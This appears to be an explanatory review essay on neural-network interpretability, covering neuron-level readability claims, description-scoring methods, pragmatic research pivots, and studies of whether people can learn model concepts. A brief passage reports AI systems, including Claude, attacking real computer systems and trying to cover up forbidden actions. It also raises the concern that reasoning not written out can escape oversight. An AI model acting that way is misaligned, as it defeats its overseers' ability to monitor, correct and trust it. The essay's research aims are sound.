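This figure is not comparable with Cammarata's 90% or with the results from 2023. The "John" neuron has one function if researchers classify it by what it adds, but two if they classify it by what activates it. The 1% figure may also be too low, because the lens could miss any second concept a neuron adds that has no single-token name.

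### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on which weak activations are counted and on what is regarded as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* is also weakly active for other voyages and for steam engines, so it looks more specific if only its strongest activations are counted. About 97% of the neurons Cammarata examined more closely were free of arbitrary mixtures when judged on strong activations alone, but these samples were small.

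Counting poles also makes the result look simpler than counting neurons would. A neuron whose positive activations mark months and negative activations mark insults would count as two poles with one job each. This is reasonable if the model uses the two signs separately, but the result doesn't mean that 90% of whole neurons have one job.

"Related" is even harder to define. Given enough intermediate steps, a person can connect almost any two subjects, and few readers would guess the link between "iy" and "do it yourself" without seeing how the neuron developed. Checkpoints are a better test than the finished model because they can show whether the intermediate meaning came first. Researchers could also show judges pairs of meanings, some from the same neuron and some from different ones, without saying which are which. If the judges rated both kinds as equally related, recursive generalization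 would explain little.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America. Cammarata also cautiously calls it "a working hypothesis". Tigges and colleagues' measurements are firmer because they require a description to predict something. Tigges and colleagues conclude that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and that the strong activations of most neurons have only a few functions.

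### Easy comparisons and familiar text

The description "food" scored 95% against random text for the watermelon neuron, so a description can reach that accuracy even when it is much too broad. The test also gives little indication of how a description would perform on ordinary text, where most neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and a judge is right 95% of the time about both active and inactive passages. In 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly select 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of the selected passages would activate the neuron.

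The writing test is better evidence that the descriptions are specific, because a vague description is hard to turn into text that produces record activations. But a description that covers only one of a neuron's functions could also pass. Good description scores also call for caution because latents from the random networks studied by Heap and colleagues received them too. Scoring neurons in a randomized copy of Qwen would show how much of the result depends on training.

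The choice of text used to test a description matters even with a perfect scoring method. A neuron that responds to "watermelon" in web text may do something else in a jailbreak, and 10 billion tokens of ordinary text might contain no example of that other behavior. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a major purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behavior in unfamiliar situations. It therefore proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, on tokens known to make models behave strangely, on jailbreaks, and on artificial patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

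### Weak activations and large numbers

Removing 92.2% of activations raised the loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that is an increase of about 0.06, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%. This average could hide larger effects on a few important tokens. If the whole increase fell on one token in 100, the probability of each of those tokens would fall by a factor of about 330.

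inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

| Dense family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
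| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Explaining everything that affects one prediction therefore takes more work in larger models, even if each neuron is easy to describe. Answering a narrower question can require far fewer neurons, such as the 200 for subject-verb agreement.

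According to the post, the figure of about 8% for Goodfire's own model excludes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. The shared expert is a part of each layer that processes every token, and counting its neurons raises the share that their method keeps to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share, but the model still needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

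Routing may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron that receives only tokens from legal documents will seem to specialize in law, even if it would respond to many other tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai used a standard clustering method instead of the router to group the same tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The post does not report this test for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

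### From readable neurons to an understood model

Neurons might be readable even if superposition exists elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream instead, where the need to compress information is greater. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into separate components and finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. This position is compatible with the toy model of superposition, because the toy model's hidden layer has no nonlinear function and so resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons.

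A complete set of neuron descriptions would also leave out the attention layers, which control what information moves from one token to another. It wouldn't explain how neurons work together, either. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons stood for related concepts, so a person can understand what each one contributes, but no single neuron contains the answer.

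Errors may also add up across layers. Tigges and colleagues measured how well simulated activations could replace an ablated neuron. Replacing every neuron in several layers at once would be a much harder test, because each layer would receive the errors of the one before. If the model still worked well, that would be strong evidence that the descriptions captured most of what its neurons do.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared explanations of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that those based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components. This supports the older view of neurons, but AlexNet predates the architectural changes that Cammarata credits with making neurons readable. The same comparison on a current language model would be more informative.

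Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, as Newsroom America reported. That number and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata's concerns how many neurons have a recognizable job, while Hilton's concerns how much of the model's computation anyone can explain. Knowing what individual neurons do is useful for understanding a model, but it doesn't show how the model works.

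### Practical aims before complete explanations

Two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. The team now uses proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for a safety goal, to check its progress. Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or steering, and designing new ones only after these fail.

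*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet recognized that it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Nanda also doubted that the original goal was achievable. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

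Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026, ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their results. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) writes that the team now favors research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mainly because the work has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what it is doing. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

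The neuron results weaken the case for DeepMind's decision more than the case for Anthropic's. If neurons are readable without a dictionary, reverse engineering takes less work than it seemed to in 2025, though large models have so many neurons that explaining one completely would still be an enormous task. Easier methods don't change the need to investigate incidents that are happening now.

Critics worry that a field loses something when it judges research by immediate results. One reader of DeepMind's post replied that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that research on a model's internals has to compete on task scores with methods that ignore the internals and need fewer resources. Work may then survive because it scores well, even if it explains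 little.

Shone and Dunlap's second post shows how much the choice of task matters. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. But the same neurons helped explain what happens when developers try to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a low score on a test of that knowledge would not reveal.

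## Tests of whether people understand and can use the representations

Language models judged most of the descriptions discussed so far, but finding out whether people understand a representation requires testing people. Some studies test whether people can learn what a unit or direction stands for well enough to predict its activity. Others test whether a model arranges objects or words the way people do.

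A model's representations can resemble human concepts without people being able to understand them, and the reverse is also possible. A model could group animals exactly as people do and still have neurons that nobody can understand. A chess program could use an idea that no player has thought of but that players can learn. Resembling human concepts is also not one of the four senses of "interpretable", because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

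### Predicting which image activates a unit

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked more than 1,900 people to predict the behavior of single units in nine image models. Participants saw the nine images that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units per model, with 30 people for each unit.

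When the examples were real photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. They did worse with synthetic images, which a program generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images, but neither larger size nor more data made their units easier to predict. None of the newer models had units that were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, then almost ten years old, and two of the most recent designs had units that were harder to predict.

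The 80% accuracy comes from an easy comparison, because one of the two new images was among the most activating in the dataset and the other was among the least. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. The descriptions of the watermelon neuron had a similar weakness when the comparison was with random text. People can recognize what activates a unit most strongly without knowing how it usually behaves.

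This experiment tests the third sense of "interpretable", although participants formed their own idea of what the unit responds to from examples instead of reading a description. It is now old, and it is weak evidence about language models, where people would have to find what passages of text have in common. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the classifier that Cammarata retrained and found much easier to read. Repeating the experiment with both versions could settle part of a current dispute by showing whether the difference is obvious to people who have not spent years studying neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, which helps explain why researchers prefer automated judges.

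### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could decode many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

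AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to guide a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activations along the continuation it chose, *z*⁺, with those along continuations it rejected, *z*⁻. They looked for a vector *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*,

or the reverse, for plans that avoid something. Among the vectors that met these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, so that it would involve few units.

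Suppose the network has two units. Their activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 0) along the chosen continuation, and (1, 1) at both steps along the rejected one. If the chosen continuation's score under *v* must be at least 1 higher at each step, the smallest solution is (0.5, 0), which ignores the second unit. A minimum margin is necessary because a vector of zeros would otherwise meet the conditions.

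To find advanced concepts, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. They then applied two filters.

The first test was whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so they had learned something specific to the concept. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

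The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through AlphaZero's network, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from each set of directions. The novelty score was the error with the human set minus the error with AlphaZero's, so errors of 0.3 and 0.2 gave a score of 0.1. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set gave the smaller error however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The score measures what is unusual in recorded human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so a concept could score as novel even if grandmasters know it but rarely get to play it.

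The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
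|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the Black king's position just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and improved from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

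Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small. For these results to produce a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error between concepts must be at least 0.3. At 0.3, the average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but it is less certain than reported.

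The experiment also had no human control group. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities and call the result a proof of concept. They had already included a control for the student networks by training some of them on random positions. Showing a few grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would provide a similar control for people.

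The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes one of the failures, which involved the concept of gaining space while behind in material. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but missed the finer points of the plan. In a later puzzle, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move. The preprint suggests that some concepts may need more examples. It also attributes many of the differences between AlphaZero's style and that of human players to training. AlphaZero trained against an opponent as strong as itself and was not rewarded for winning quickly, so it tends to play the best move even if the resulting game is long and complicated. People get tired and play opponents who make mistakes, so they often choose a safer or simpler move.

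Of these studies, this one comes closest to the fourth sense of "interpretable", because the players got better at predicting what AlphaZero would do. The concepts were not interpretable in the third sense, because Schut and colleagues found them hard to put into words without oversimplifying them. People can therefore learn a representation from examples before anyone has a good description of it.

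### Judging similarity as people do

Most research on whether models resemble people uses judgments of similarity. In an odd-one-out test, participants see three objects and pick the one that least resembles the other two. From many such choices, researchers can give each object a vector whose dot products with other vectors predict the answers. If *S*ₐᵦ is the dot product for objects *a* and *b*, the probability that *a* and *b* belong together and *c* is the odd one out is

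exp(*S*ₐᵦ) / (exp(*S*ₐᵦ) + exp(*S*ₐ꜀) + exp(*S*ᵦ꜀)).

If the dot product is 2 for a dog and a fish, and 0 for each of them paired with a fern, the fern is the odd one out 79% of the time.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that compared base and post-trained models, gave this test to models instead of people. They collected 4.7 million judgments from the models about 1,854 objects and summarized them in 66 dimensions that they could interpret. The objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgments, and the dimensions matched activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, scenes and faces. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are fundamentally similar to human ones but not identical.

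The 66 dimensions summarize the models' answers, not their activations. Many internal arrangements can produce the same answers, so the study does not show that the models' internals are interpretable in any of the four senses. Some resemblance is also expected because people wrote the models' training text.

The resemblance has limits that fit this explanation. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people well on properties such as emotional tone, but less well on those that depend on the senses or on movement. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4 was closer to people than GPT-3.5 was, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images. The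 two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the images were responsible, and both models are now old.

People also leave out details when they form concepts. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) gives the example of someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground and remembers only a big scary dog near children. The shorter version takes less memory and is easier to apply to other situations, but it loses the breed and the color. The paper measures how people and language models trade off compression against meaning, using the grouping of words and the geometry of their vectors. It cautions that these measures don't capture every aspect of human abstraction. Two systems could compress equally well and still discard different details.

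*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, 2026) compares models with people without asking for judgments. It uses a language model's sparse autoencoder latents to predict brain activity in eight people as they listened to 200 sentences. The latents that captured the most general information predicted this activity best. Surprisal alone, the −log *p* of the pre-training loss, also explained activity in frontal language regions relatively well. The participants never saw the latents, so the experiment tests whether brains and models represent similar information, not whether people can understand a model.

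### Training models toward human judgments

How closely a model resembles people depends partly on its training, and developers can increase the resemblance. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, fine-tuned several image models to judge similarity more like people do. They started with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. Even this is little data for fine-tuning large models, so they first built a teacher model by applying a learned linear map to an existing model's activations. The map raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44% to 62%, close to the 67% limit set by people's disagreements with each other.

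The teacher then judged 10 million sets of three images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The other models trained to match its probabilities, with a penalty if their weights moved too far from their starting values.

To test the result, the team collected new judgments from 473 people. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Images in each set | Agreement before | Agreement after | Agreement between people |
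|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70% to 94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were on broad distinctions. Before fine-tuning, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit that shared their colors or textures, and afterward it placed them near other animals. The models' uncertainty also came to match how long people took to answer. Scores above the level of human agreement don't mean the models understood the task better than people. The human figure compares one person with the majority of the others, while the models' figure compares the models with the majority of all participants, in which individual quirks partly cancel out.

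The fine-tuned models were also better at ordinary tasks. A simple classifier trained on their activations, with only one labeled example of each class, did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. This is evidence that the models became more interpretable in the first sense, since the categories were easier to decode. Accuracy on a set of photographs that often mislead image models rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

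Eight of the 40 comparisons showed no improvement. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that human judgments contain mistakes and contradictions, vary between people and cultures, and depend on context, which their models ignore. A model that copies an average judgment may therefore lose distinctions useful for a technical task.

They also did not test whether people understood the fine-tuned models better. There is little reason to expect more readable neurons, because the part of the training objective that rewards humanlike judgments depends only on dot products between activation vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves these unchanged. In the month example, the dot product of April and October is 25 both before the rotation, when their vectors are (3, 4) and (7, 1), and after it, when they are (−4, 3) and (−1, 7). A model could match human similarity judgments perfectly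 in either arrangement. The penalty on the weights keeps a model close to its original arrangement but doesn't make that arrangement more readable.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared how well people could predict each model's units with how closely the model's decisions resembled people's, and found that the units of more humanlike models were not easier to predict. Nine models are too few to rule out a relationship, but humanlike behavior did not guarantee predictable units. Repeating the test on Muttenthaler and colleagues' models before and after fine-tuning would be much more informative.

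### New words for machine concepts

If a model's concepts differ from ours, describing them in familiar words may hide the difference. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should invent new words for such concepts. Its example is a unit that OpenAI called the "sentiment neuron" in 2017. The name suggests that the unit tracks what people mean by sentiment, whereas a new word would remind researchers that they still have to find out whether it does. A useful word is also general enough to apply in many situations, and people can combine it with other words.

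One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word. Each training example contains a prompt that uses the word, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. In one experiment, the new word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the Gemma model nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

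That experiment taught a human concept to a model. Another used a new word for the kind of answer that Gemma rates highly. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the prompt asked for extremely "good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the reverse. In one example, the reversed prompt made Gemma refuse to give a recipe, and refusals were often the answers it rated lowest. These results concern the second sense of "interpretable", because changing the word's vector changes the model's behavior. The experiments had no human participants, so they do not show that people understood the new words.

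The most serious objection to coining new words is that a longer description in existing words is enough. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a long description is too cumbersome to use repeatedly, just as it would be cumbersome to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but in making it they concede that people could understand the concept without one.

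A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), provides evidence for the objection. It trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, then asked the model to describe each word in plain English and put the description into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behavior and the target, and the descriptions closed 83%. For one concept, frequent use of the word "like", the description closed only 32% of the gap, while the new word closed all of it. People had chosen all seven concepts in advance, so the results may not extend to concepts that only a machine has.

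The same experiments also show that a familiar word can affect a model's behavior in a way that its ordinary meaning doesn't suggest to people. Gemma had been trained to give single-sentence answers in response to a new word. When asked for synonyms of that word, it suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, also gave much shorter answers, with the median falling from 37 sentences to 4. Both models treated "lack" as a request for brevity, which few people would guess.

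Testing whether people need new words to understand a model's concepts would require concepts found inside the model, not ones chosen beforehand. One group could learn a new word from examples of its use, a second could read a long description, and a third could see only the examples, as the grandmasters did. If the first group predicted the model's behavior on new prompts no better than the others, the new word would be convenient but not necessary for understanding.
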